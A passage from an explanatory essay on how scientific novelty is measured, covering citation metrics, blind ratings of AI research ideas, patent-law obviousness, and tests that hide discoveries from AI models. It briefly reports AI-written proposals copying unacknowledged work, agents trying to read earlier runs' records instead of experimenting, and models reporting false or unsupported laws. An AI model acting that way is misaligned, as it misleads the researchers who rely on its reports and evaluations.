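The critics recommend leaving out all works with no recorded references, which removes the errors but also some of the most original work. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen that opened the study of quantum entanglement had no references, and neither did the work in which Dennis Gabor introduced holography. The index gives the same perfect score to a paper that started a field and to one whose references were left out of the record by mistake.

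Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, doubt that better data would help. Three later papers are enough to give a paper a positive score. If two cite it without its sources and one cites it with them, it gets (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Using data from a 2026 *Science* article by Cui and colleagues that linked disruption to scientists' age, Larrègue and Gingras ranked countries by their share of papers with positive scores. Iraq came first with 57.5%, Nigeria second with 56%, and China 66th with 26.9%. The ten most "disruptive" countries published an average of 1,836 papers, against 27,196 for the ten least. Few people would accept this as a ranking of scientific breakthroughs. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors in small research systems may cite local work in place of the international literature.

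### Which counts could register a new building block

Lin, Evans and Wu (2022) contrast the two main measures. Atypical pairing measures how research draws on earlier work, and disruption measures how it comes to eclipse that work. Neither measures whether a paper contains something absent from the earlier work.

Röntgen discovered X-rays with familiar equipment, so a modern version of his paper would cite the usual journals on electrical discharges and score as conventional by Uzzi's method. That method detects only new pairs of cited journals, and a new phenomenon has no journal to cite. The model of Shi and Evans covers larger sets, but it is also designed to detect surprising arrangements of existing items. A keyword that appears for the first time has no history from which to calculate how surprising it is.

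Patent codes can record a new building block, but only after examiners decide that the technology deserves a new code. The disruption index could give Röntgen a high score if later physicists cited him and stopped citing his predecessors. It would give the same score to a clear restatement of old results that became the standard reference, so a high score can reflect a new building block but doesn't show that there is one. Both measures also take time, and a five-year wait doesn't help anyone who must decide next month whether an AI system has discovered something.

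New words are perhaps the most direct sign of novelty, since a new phenomenon usually gets a name. Park's team found that the number of different words in titles, as a share of all words, fell by more than three-quarters in every field. But this ratio falls whenever a collection of text grows, because common words repeat, so it is a poor measure of how often new concepts appear.

### Blind ratings of research ideas

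Experts can judge an idea as soon as they read it. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University ran the best-known test of this kind, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Forty-nine of them each wrote a research proposal. A system built on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated thousands of ideas on the same topics and picked the best. The team put all the proposals into one format, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which ones the system had written.

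The reviewers gave the AI proposals an average of 5.64 out of ten for novelty and the human proposals 4.84, but rated the AI proposals slightly lower for feasibility. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Discovery Models* that the AI proposals also lacked variety and that the model was poor at evaluating its own ideas. Variety matters because a reviewer who reads one proposal cannot tell that the system would give other people much the same one.

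The reviewers' verdicts matched each other only about 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The same comparison gave 66% for reviews at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where reviewers judged finished papers that included results.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang followed this up in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), which randomly assigned each of 43 researchers a proposal written by either an expert or the AI system. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. The scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. After execution, the AI ideas no longer scored higher than the human ideas, and on some measures they scored lower.

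The fall in novelty is odd, because spending three months on an idea does not change whether anyone had proposed it before. Either the researchers changed the ideas as they worked, or the first reviewers were responding to something other than novelty, such as unfamiliar wording for a method that turned out to be familiar once someone had to write the code. If the second explanation is right, the original result is evidence more about how the proposals read than about what they contained.

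Both experiments used a 2024 model that is now several generations old, so they don't show how novel proposals from today's models are. Their findings about reviewers are less likely to be out of date.

### Borrowing that reviewers miss

A reviewer can only compare a proposal with what she has read, so in a blind review the knowledge base is whatever she remembers.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi of the Indian Institute of Science asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written research documents and look for sources the documents had copied. The experts found that 24% either paraphrased existing work, with a method that matched the original step by step, or borrowed heavily from it. Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the original authors. None of these documents acknowledged its source, and automated plagiarism detectors, which mostly compare wording,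 did poorly at catching them.

The same sort of text can get high novelty ratings from experts who assume good faith and fail with experts who search for its source. The 24% would count against AI in particular only if an equally determined search found a lower rate in human proposals, and scientists do reinvent one another's methods. Either way, the finding is a serious problem for blind ratings. Adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them has read the paper that the proposal copies.

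Reviewers' own interests may also affect their ratings. In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, a system called SciMuse proposed collaborations between pairs of scientists, and about 100 research group leaders rated the ideas. They gave lower ratings when the two fields were further apart. But each rater was one of the two proposed collaborators, so the result could mean either that distant combinations make worse ideas or that people prefer ideas close to their own work. This matters for measuring novelty because Uzzi's method and the model of Shi and Evans would score combinations of distant fields highest.

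### Measuring what a community would think of

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) combine counting with human ratings in *The Alien Space of Science*. They used a language model to break 16,068 papers about language models into recurring methods, which they grouped into 273 "idea atoms". One small model learned which atoms tend to occur in the same paper, and so which combinations are coherent. A second learned, from the past work of 39,791 authors, which combinations some group of them is well placed to propose. The system then looks for coherent combinations that no such group is well placed to propose. A program can therefore calculate the reference class for judging novelty.

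To check the method, the team rebuilt it using only papers from before 2025 and ranked all 1,143,135 combinations of three atoms. The top 10,000 for coherence included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. Of the 2,424, 1,013 had already occurred together in an earlier paper, and the top 10,000 included 733 of these. It included 29, or 2%, of the 1,411 new combinations, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Giving some weight to combinations that authors were unlikely to propose raised the number of new combinations included to 40. Predicting which old combinations people will reuse is thus far easier than predicting new ones, even when the building blocks are fixed.

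The blind ratings were much less informative. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees each read one idea from each of four methods, all written up by the same model. The new system and Claude Opus 4.7 tied at an average overall score of 4.03, while atoms picked at random scored 3.75 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.68. With 40 reviews in total and one rater per idea, these differences could easily be noise. But it seems a good writer can make a random combination sound almost as promising as a carefully chosen one.

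As in the Stanford follow-up, carrying out the ideas changed the results. An automated research system ran experiments on all 40 ideas and wrote reports, which an AI judge, GPT-5.5, compared in pairs. The random ideas now ranked clearly last.

To check the AI judge's reliability, the team had 50 qualified people compare ten pairs of these reports, with five people for each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time. If one report in each pair is really better and the experts make independent mistakes, two experts who are each right with probability *p* agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 0.58 when *p* is 0.7. A majority of five such experts would be right about 84% of the time, so expert judgement can still be useful when agreement is low, provided there are several experts.

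The AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time. The same reasoning implies that it would be right 95% of the time, which is hard to believe. With only ten pairs, the true rate of agreement could be from about 54% to 80%, and the judge may match the experts' tastes rather than judge quality more accurately. The assumption that mistakes are independent also fails in the cases that matter for novelty, such as when every expert has missed the same earlier paper.

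Artiles and colleagues accept that their system can only recombine concepts already in the literature, and that it would need a way to expand its vocabulary to produce new ones. They also warn that it cannot determine whether a combination is missing because researchers never thought of it or because they considered it too dangerous to pursue. They therefore recommend using the method only in fields where recombining published ideas carries little risk.

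## How patent law has tried to draw the line

To rule on a patent, examiners and judges must decide whether it covers an invention or only a combination that anyone in the trade would have made. US courts have been refining a rule for this since 1851, which is probably the longest any institution has spent trying to separate the two.

The rule applies to inventions, which leaves out many scientific discoveries. US courts refuse patents on laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas, and the European Patent Convention excludes discoveries, scientific theories and mathematical methods. Röntgen could have patented an X-ray machine but not X-rays, and nobody can patent a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

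### Doorknobs and flashes of genius

The first major ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* (1851), was about doorknobs. John Hotchkiss and two partners held a patent on clay or porcelain knobs with a cavity that widened towards the bottom. The maker poured in molten metal, which set and held the shank in place. Other people had already made clay knobs and used the same cavity and shank in metal ones. The partners argued that their patent was valid if combining the clay knob with this fastening took skill and thought and gave a better, cheaper knob. The trial judge told the jury that the patent was void if the work took no more ingenuity than that of "an ordinary mechanic acquainted with the business", and the Supreme Court agreed.

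The law still uses the mechanic from *Hotchkiss* as a reference class for judging inventions. For a century after *Hotchkiss*, judges also asked whether a thing showed "invention", which they had trouble defining. In *Cuno Engineering v. Automatic Devices* (1941), a case about a car's cigarette lighter that switched itself off, Justice William O. Douglas wrote that a new device must reveal "the flash of creative genius, not merely the skill of the calling". This shifted attention from the device to its inventor's mind, although a device doesn't show whether its inventor had a sudden insight or developed it over years.

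In a 1950 case involving the A&P chain, the Supreme Court struck down a patent on a supermarket checkout counter with a three-sided frame that slid groceries to the cashier. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that courts should examine combinations of old parts with special care, and that these parts did only what they had always done. "Two and two have been added together, and still they make only four," he wrote. That year Learned Hand, an appeals judge, called invention "as fugitive, impalpable, wayward, and vague a phantom" as any concept in law.

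In the Patent Act of 1952, Congress replaced the courts' vague requirement of "invention" with a test of obviousness. The Act bars a patent if the invention as a whole would have been obvious, when it was made, to a person having ordinary skill in the field. It also provides that "Patentability shall not be negatived by the manner in which the invention was made". In *Graham v. John Deere Co.* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court read this sentence as Congress's rejection of the "flash of genius" test, but thought the level of innovation required for a patent had not changed since *Hotchkiss*.

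Patent law treats Edison's long search for a filament the same as an inspiration or a lucky accident. Congress was judging the thing made, so it didn't need to settle whether guessing or mechanical checking is creative.

### The rule that survived

The law now makes two comparisons. For novelty, an examiner compares the invention with the prior art, which includes earlier patents, publications, public uses and sales. An invention fails only if a single earlier disclosure contains every element of it, so almost any new combination passes. An invention can fail even if its inventor never saw the earlier disclosure, which makes this test close to Boden's historical novelty.

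Patent law draws the line mainly through the second comparison, obviousness. The US patent office's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the steps that the Court laid down in *Graham*. An examiner or judge determines what the prior art contains, how the invention differs from it, and how much skill is ordinary in the field before deciding whether the differences would have been obvious. They may also consider what happened in the market, such as whether others had tried and failed. Courts set the level of skill by considering factors such as how quickly the field changes and how much education its workers have.

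Patent law's test is much better specified than the skeptics' definitions. The prior art before a stated date is the knowledge base, and the skilled person is the reference class. The applicant must also write a claim, a sentence listing the invention's elements, so nobody can choose new building blocks after the fact. The test leaves open which ways of joining the elements are obvious.

### The adjustable pedal

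The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007). In older cars, the accelerator pedal pulled a cable that opened the throttle. By the 1990s, many cars had a computer that controlled the throttle, using an electronic sensor to detect the pedal's position. Separately, inventors had designed pedals that drivers of different heights could slide forward or back. Steven Engelgau patented an adjustable pedal with the sensor on a pivot that stayed still when the driver moved the pedal. Teleflex, which held the rights, sued its rival KSR for making a similar pedal.

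All the parts already existed:

| Earlier design | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Asano | An adjustable pedal whose pivot stays fixed |
| The '936 patent | A sensor on the pivot of a pedal |
| Smith | Advice to put the sensor on a fixed part, so that the wires don't wear out |
| Rixon | An adjustable pedal with the sensor in the footpad, where the wires chafed |
| The '068 patent and Chevrolet trucks | Ready-made sensors that fit onto existing pedals |

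The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that handles US patent cases, nevertheless refused to call the pedal obvious without a trial. It strictly required some teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine the earlier designs. Asano had designed his pedal to keep the force needed to push it constant, so the court saw no reason for someone with Engelgau's aims to start from his design.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that familiar things often have obvious uses beyond their main purpose. A designer who wanted to update Asano's pedal for the new engines would only have had to decide where to put the sensor. The '936 patent would have led the designer to put it on the pedal, and Smith would have led them to choose a part that doesn't move. The obvious such part is the pivot.

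In KSR v. Teleflex (2007), Justice Kennedy wrote that nearly all inventions rely on old building blocks, and that claimed discoveries will almost necessarily be "combinations of what, in some sense, is already known". He took this as a reason not to reject a patent merely because each part was old. But the skilled person can also combine known things, since he is "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". A court must therefore ask whether the combination does more than yield predictable results.

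Two earlier cases show what the Court meant. In one, an inventor had put a radiant-heat burner on a paving machine. The burner and the paver each did what they would have done separately, and the patent failed. In the other, Bert Adams had made a battery that used water instead of the usual acid, with electrodes of magnesium and cuprous chloride. Each substitute was known, but his patent survived because the literature warned against such electrodes and the battery worked unexpectedly well. Patents on combinations still survive challenges today. Esfandiari (2026) reports in *Federal Circuit Upholds PTAB Findings That Google Failed to Prove VR Viewer* that in November 2026 the Federal Circuit upheld findings that Google had not shown three patents on hand-held virtual-reality viewers to be obvious.

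Predictability is a better criterion than Jackson's arithmetic because it defines the sum of the parts as what a skilled person would have expected from them. It also resembles the frontier of Uzunoglu and colleagues, except that no one in court calculates the probability.

Predictability isn't enough by itself, though. Kennedy wrote that if engineers face a known problem and have a finite number of identified, predictable solutions, trying each of them is ordinary skill. Edison's case would depend on whether his thousands of candidate materials were a predictable set, which is arguable.

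### Would, not could

To judge whether an invention is obvious, European examiners find the closest prior art, identify how the invention differs from it, and state the technical problem that the difference solves. Then they ask whether a skilled person with that problem would have reached the invention. Under the European Patent Office's "could-would approach", the invention is obvious only if something in the prior art, even implicitly, *would* have prompted the person to make the change in the expectation of some improvement. It isn't enough that the person *could* have made it.

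This removes much of what makes the recombination thesis trivial, because an invention like Arthur and Polak's adder isn't obvious just because someone could build it from known parts. The American rule is similar in practice. In the pedal case, Kennedy found that a designer could have combined Asano's pedal with a sensor and would have seen the benefit of doing so.

The European guidelines also count an invention as obvious if reaching it takes several steps, each obvious in light of those before it. This is sensible when an engineer can check each step before taking the next, but it would be a poor rule for a long search without feedback, where each move can be likely even though the whole sequence is unlikely.

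### How reliable the verdicts are

Judges who apply the same rule to the same invention often disagree. The patent in *Graham* was for a clamp that protected plows from shocks in rocky soil. One appeals court upheld it because the combination gave an old result more cheaply, and another rejected it because the result wasn't new. The patent office allowed Engelgau's claim, a district court struck it down, the Federal Circuit revived it, and the Supreme Court struck it down again.

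These reversals had two causes. The patent office had rejected a broader version of Engelgau's claim, and allowed the narrower one because it specified a fixed pivot. Nobody had shown the office Asano's pedal, which also had a fixed pivot. Better searching can fix this kind of gap in the knowledge base, which also lets copied research proposals past expert reviewers. (Since October 2025 the office has run a pilot programme that sends applicants the results of an AI search for prior art before examination, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026).) But the Federal Circuit and the Supreme Court had the same documents and disagreed about what a pedal designer would have made of them, which no search would have resolved.

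Hindsight makes such judgements harder. In 2006 the law professor Gregory Mandel published an experiment in which mock jurors read about a problem an inventor had faced. In one scenario, about a quarter of those who didn't know the answer thought a solution would have been obvious, compared with about three-quarters of those who had been told what the inventor did. Warning people about hindsight helped only a little. Mandel's jurors were not engineers, so some of the gap may come from people in the first group assuming that a problem they couldn't solve would also be hard for a skilled person. Even so, a gap that large is worrying, because every court that judges obviousness already knows the answer.

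Requiring written evidence of a motivation to combine known ideas was partly a defence against hindsight. Kennedy acknowledged that danger but thought a rigid rule left too little room for common sense. Any test of novelty involves the same trade-off. A rule based only on explicit hints in documents is easier to apply consistently, but it will credit people with inventing things that were too obvious for anyone to write down.

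John Allison and Mark Lemley found in 1998 that courts had invalidated about 46% of the patents whose validity they finally decided between 1989 and 1996. Owners and challengers tend to settle the clear cases, so the ones that reach a decision are unusually close. The figure therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of all patents are invalid, or that examiners do little better than chance.

### A skilled person with AI

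The skilled person has always had the ordinary tools of the trade, which now include language models. If AI raises the level of ordinary skill, more inventions become obvious. In *Flash of Inspiration*, Perritt (2026) considers the extreme case, in which AI can invent nearly anything on request. If the skilled person has the same AI, then everything is obvious and nothing can be patented.

An invention isn't obvious just because a system could produce it, since the system might not do so. Borges's imaginary library contains a description of every invention, but that doesn't make any of them obvious. Still, the bar for non-obviousness would certainly rise in fields where people routinely solve problems by asking a model.

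Perritt's own solution is to distinguish Thomas Edison's methodical experiments from Nikola Tesla's sudden insights. He argues that AI can imitate the first but not the second, so inventions that come from flashes of inspiration will stay patentable. Perritt treats the flash as a reason why an invention was unpredictable and, unlike the *Cuno* test, does not require one from every inventor. But his distinction has the same difficulty, because a patent claim describes the invention and not how anyone thought of it. Tesla is also an awkward example, because although he said the idea for his alternating-current motor came to him suddenly, the physicist Galileo Ferraris independently arrived at the same principle, a rotating magnetic field, within a few years.

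Perritt's view that AI has no such insights is the skeptics' position applied to patent law. European law imagines a skilled person, whom Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues call "a somewhat implausible character" in *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*. This person knows all the literature but has no inventive ability, which is almost exactly how skeptics describe a language model. If the skeptics were right, whatever a model readily proposed would be good evidence of what is obvious under that law.

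Some people who wrote to the US patent office wanted it to treat whatever AI contributes to an invention as obvious, or at least to presume so until the applicant shows otherwise. Others replied that using AI shouldn't make an invention any more likely to be obvious. The text of the 1952 Act supports the second group, since how someone made an invention doesn't count against it. The European position is similar. A passage that Just Patent Law (2026) quotes from a recent case about DABUS, an AI system named as an inventor, says that AI-generated inventions can involve an inventive step if they aren't obvious to a skilled person.

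Officials have mostly avoided the harder question of what tools the skilled person has. In its 2024 request, the USPTO asked whether the "person" must be human and how it should decide which AI tools are in common use, but took no position. Its November 2025 guidance covers who counts as an inventor. The test is whether a human had a complete idea of the invention in mind, and the office's *Artificial intelligence resources* page explains that the same standard applies whether or not someone used AI. The guidance doesn't discuss inventiveness, according to AIPPI's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*. AIPPI, an international association of patent specialists, has proposed that the skilled person should use AI only where people would expect the average worker in the field to.

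Gierse and colleagues reported that the prevailing view in Europe in autumn 2025 was that the skilled person did not yet routinely use generative AI. The European Patent Office's appeal boards had also refused to treat a chatbot's answers as evidence of what such a person would understand, partly because nobody knew what its training data contained or whether it included later publications. In *AI and inventive step* (August 2026), the law firm Carpmaels & Ransford still described "would, not could" as central for inventions made with AI.

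Gierse and colleagues, who are patent attorneys, point out that using archived models would address the objection about dates. Anyone can still download Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. For a patent application filed after its release, a challenger could partly measure obviousness by giving the model the technical problem and seeing whether it proposes the claimed solution.

A language model gives different answers on different runs, however, so the parties would have to agree on how many answers to collect and how many must match. Suppose an archived model proposes the claimed solution in 5% of its answers. A challenger who runs it 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing the solution at least once, and one who runs it 100 times has a chance above 99%. A match obtained this way would prove only that the model could have found the invention, since 95% of its answers would suggest something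 else.

The wording of the question is harder to fix. European examiners define the technical problem by comparing the finished invention with what came before, so nobody could have asked the model that question in 2023. Examiners are supposed to keep any hint of the solution out of the problem, but identifying the problem can be much of the invention. A well-informed question can therefore help a model without anyone intending it, much as the partial explanations did in the materials experiment of Uzunoglu and colleagues.

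## Experiments that hide a discovery from a model

An archived language model gives a rough idea of which discoveries were possible when its developers trained it. Some researchers now test this directly with a withheld-discovery test, which keeps a known discovery from a model and checks whether the model can find it. If the discovery appears nowhere in the training text, the test rules out recall, which could otherwise explain an impressive answer from a model trained on most of the web.

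Hiding a discovery from a model does not rule out recombination. A model that finds the hidden result may have combined things it read, as Darwin combined Malthus with what he knew about breeding pigeons. But the test can measure how often a given searcher reaches a discovery from a given knowledge base, which historians have to guess.

Experimenters can hide a discovery by training a model only on old text, by inventing laws of nature that nobody has written about, or by using results published after the model's training data ends. Uzunoglu and colleagues took the last approach with their new materials.

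### The Einstein Test

According to Zaruko's *The Einstein Test*, Hassabis proposed his general-relativity test, with training data that ends in 1911, in an interview at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore on 17 February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that if a system can pass, "that would be AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human mental abilities).

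The choice of year matters because Einstein published the principle of equivalence in his 1907 review and used it in a 1911 paper to predict the bending of starlight. A system trained on physics published through 1911 would therefore start with the step that Zahavy considers the leap. It would still have to think of using the metric, find the field equations and work out which of Einstein's assumptions to drop, which would be a remarkable achievement. But someone who agrees with Zahavy could fairly reply that Einstein had already done the part that matters. Ending the training text in 1906 would also hide the principle but keep special relativity.

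In May 2026 David Benrimoh, the computer scientist David Harel and three colleagues set out a fuller procedure, which they also called the Einstein Test:

1. The developers submit their system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles a dataset of everything people knew before it. The system may learn from nothing else.
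3. The testing team tells the system which problems scientists of the time could not solve.
4. Experts act as research assistants. If the system asks for an experiment, they supply the result, provided that scientists of the period had done the experiment or could have. If not, the system may design its own approach, and the experts have to see that someone carries it out.
5. The system runs until it announces an answer or gives up. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it.

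Benrimoh and his colleagues left the details, including the time limit and the number of breakthroughs a system must reproduce, to historians and AI experts.

The test's pass mark, formal equivalence, is one of its best features because it is much more definite than asking whether an answer is transformative. Feynman reached the same equations for gravity as Einstein by a very different route, through quantum field theory, and this rule would pass both.

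The rule for ending a run is harsher, because a system fails if it asserts that an incorrect answer is correct. Einstein would have failed in 1913 with his draft theory. A fairer test would let a system assert a wrong answer, check it against evidence such as Mercury's orbit, and try again.

Benrimoh and his colleagues warn that the instructions in the third step are hard to write without giving something away, and one of their own examples does this. For special relativity, they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But nobody had observed this effect by 1905. It was a consequence of the theory, so asking about it gives the system part of the answer.

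### Models trained on old text

The closest attempts so far use vintage language models, which developers train only on text written before a chosen date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, introduces one called TypewriterLM and compares it with others. The table shows three of these models. Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and a model with more of them can usually do more.

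| Model | Parameters | Training text | Text ends | Easy school science questions right | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 1900 | 36.7% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | 43.3% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 | 55.8% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

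The science questions are multiple choice, usually with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with only 4 billion parameters, scores 77.4%. For the last two columns, Luo and colleagues asked tuned versions of the models about historical events and counted an event as recalled if the answer added something correct to the description in the question. Under a stricter rule that also required the right year, TypewriterLM recalled only 6.2% of the events from before its cutoff.

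The developer Michael Hla built GPT-1900 to see whether a model could discover relativity and quantum physics by itself. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) cites his project, which he called Machina Mirabilis, as an attempt at the kind of test Hassabis proposed. Hla described the results of landmark experiments to the model and asked it to explain them. Its striking answers included the statement that light is made up of definite quantities of energy and the suggestion that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. But Hla thought the model was too small to reason meaningfully.

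These answers are weak evidence of discovery. Newton argued that light consists of particles, and a model that had read two centuries of arguments about his theory could produce a similar sentence without the concept of a quantum. Hla also gave the model a large hint by selecting the experiments that mattered, even if he told it nothing about what they meant. Physicists in 1900 did not know which experiments those were.

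Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, who built Talkie-1930, ran a less ambitious test that is easier to interpret. They showed the model a few short programs in Python, a programming language that dates from 1991, and asked it to write others. It managed only very simple programs or small changes to the examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, it wrote the decoder by changing an addition to a subtraction. The change is tiny, but the model cannot have remembered it from a book printed before 1931.

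Later text gets into these models' training data in several ways. Talkie-1930 correctly named the person who was US president in 1936. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's anachronisms, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series. The library had dated some of these publications by the year the series began, so much later volumes passed the filter. A single misdated volume about Einstein could spoil a test on relativity.

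Tuning can also leak modern ideas into a vintage model. The model has to be trained to answer questions, and the easiest way is to have a modern model write the example answers, as was done for GPT-1900. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers made from the words of a passage written before 1913, plus some basic grammatical words. A modern model still wrote questions for the first thousand examples, although people checked them.

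The leaks may be larger than the last column of the table suggests, because a model that recalls little of what it has read will also recall little of what leaked. If the models recalled leaked events as readily as earlier ones, the training text would cover roughly 1.5% to 3% as many later events as earlier ones, though some of the answers may be lucky guesses. TimeCapsuleLLM, which has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on text up to 1875, recalled no later events, but this is not good evidence that its data is clean because it also recalled only 0.5% of earlier ones.

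The small amount of old text limits all these models. Meta trained Llama 3, a model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as Talkie-1930 and almost 700 times as many as GPT-1900. TypewriterLM's training text is also entirely in English, and nearly 98% of it comes from one collection of books at Harvard. Einstein published in German, and Ricci and Levi-Civita wrote in French about the mathematics he needed. A model trained only on English text up to 1911 would probably lack much of the material Einstein had available.

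### What a failure or a pass would show

Today's models that might be capable of deriving general relativity were trained on thousands of accounts of it, and the vintage models trained without those accounts struggle with school science. If a vintage model fails the test, the most likely explanation is that the model is weak, which we already knew from its other scores.

Even a strong model could fail the test for reasons that have little to do with recombination. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it too, and we don't conclude that they could only recombine known ideas. Suppose a system had a 1% chance of finding the theory on each attempt. It would need 69 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, and about 300 for a 95% chance. A test that allows one attempt would almost certainly miss this valuable ability.

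*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* argues, more hopefully, that if AI systems could rediscover known theories in controlled tests but made no comparable advances in the real world, the reason might lie in physics. The remaining theories could be too complicated or too hard to test by experiment. This is a sensible way to use the tests, but it requires systems that can already pass some of them.

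A pass would be far more informative. It would refute the claim that no system trained on human text could have discovered general relativity. It would not refute the recombination thesis, because its defenders already say that Einstein combined Maxwell's fields with Riemann's geometry, and they would say the same about the machine. But a skeptic who says the machine only recombined known ideas would have to accept that recombination can produce general relativity, and could no longer cite it as a discovery that requires something more.

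Balani and Panda describe a view in which language models have a "stochastic core" and only appear to reason towards an explanation. Someone who holds this view could accept that a model passed the test by writing down Einstein's equations, but deny that it had inferred them. No result of a withheld-discovery test could refute that, since the test examines only answers. US patent law avoids this argument because it disregards how someone made an invention.

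### Invented worlds

A model cannot have learned an invented law from an old journal, so experimenters can use invented worlds to test the strongest models available. Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha ran such a test at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), they respond to the argument that language models can only derive simple consequences of rules they have already seen.

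Rowstron and Chadha built five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world had around five hidden rules that differed from how things behave on earth, and three to six instruments for acting on the world or measuring it. They keep the rules secret to keep them out of the training data of future models.

A system called Albert, made up of several copies of a language model with different jobs, explored each world. An explorer makes the first observations. A theorist then proposes several hypotheses, with experiments to test them, and a director picks one. A technician runs the experiment, and a chronicler condenses the records when they get too long. The cycle repeats until the director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. Because every model gets the same set-up, differences in score should come mostly from the models themselves.

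OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one of the causal relationships. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two rules in chemistry but every causal relationship. Neither found more than three rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and each of these worlds had some rules that no model found. If every world had exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25. Scores rose considerably over the six months before June 2026, and OpenAI and Google have both released stronger models since.

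The scoring was generous. Each model had three runs in each world, and only the best one counted, so a model with a one-in-three chance of solving a world completely in each run would get full marks about 70% of the time. Rowstron and Chadha also didn't subtract points for false rules, so a model that found three rules and made up two scored the same as one that found three and made up none. But they did require each rule to be exactly right. Two AI graders from different companies have so far agreed on the score for every run.

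To hide a discovery from a capable agent, researchers must keep it out of everything the agent can open. Some early runs were not independent because agents could see records of previous attempts, which they sometimes tried to read instead of doing experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't consider this cheating, since old records are useful evidence, but they now isolate each run.

In ARIA's worlds, Albert knows that there are rules to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, removed this hint too. They put models in a simulated room with balls and boxes, and told them only to explore. In 14 versions of the room, they had changed one law of physics. In one, two balls rise together when they are close. To score, a model had to notice that something was odd, identify the law precisely and support its conclusion with experiments.

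GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. Claude Opus 5 also identified the right law in 16.7% of its runs, but its experiments never fully supported its report. In one room, a constant force acted on a red ball but stopped for a while after any push. Astra saw the ball start moving unexpectedly, dropped its plan and investigated. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its planned tests.

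This test comes closer than the others to what Bell Burnell did when she noticed the scruff on her chart. It also measures how much a hint helps. When Yang and colleagues told Astra that the laws might be different and gave it a clue about the room, it succeeded in 12 of 42 runs (28.6%), up from 7 of 42 (16.7%), though chance could account for some of the difference. Letting Astra build its own apparatus also seemed to help, since its success rate fell to 4.8% when it couldn't.

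The models were also prone to reporting laws that didn't exist. One room had ordinary physics, and the judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on it for false or unsupported claims. One model concluded that a grey tile had low friction because a ball rolled further over it, although the ball had already been moving when the model pushed it.

The laws were new to the models because the experimenters had made them up, and no model could have inferred them without experiments, which meets Hume's point about gunpowder. But somebody had to write each law as a computer program, so people could already express it in familiar terms such as force, distance and colour. A pass therefore shows that a model can find out which of many expressible laws is true, but not that it can invent a concept like temperature, which the experimenters in Florence lacked.

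In the study's closing discussion, ARIA says it isn't sure whether critics are right in their long-held view that models cannot invent categories or hypotheses "against the canon". It also worries that if models help to design the worlds, the rules may be ones that models find easy.

A good way to score these tests without relying on anyone's wording is to check the model's predictions. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a model places test particles in a simulated world, watches them move and proposes a law. One measure of success is how well the law predicts the paths of particles the model has not seen, so two laws that look different but predict the same paths get the same score.

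### Results newer than the training data

Recent discoveries can also be useful in a test. Language models learn only from text that existed when their developers collected it, so a discovery published later stays hidden until the next model comes out.

The research group Epoch AI used this for a test in October 2026, in which the hidden discovery was a training method called SDPO. In ordinary reinforcement learning on code, a model learns only how good each attempt was overall, even though a failed program often produces an error message that shows what went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, which turns such messages into detailed feedback on the attempt, with the model acting as its own teacher.

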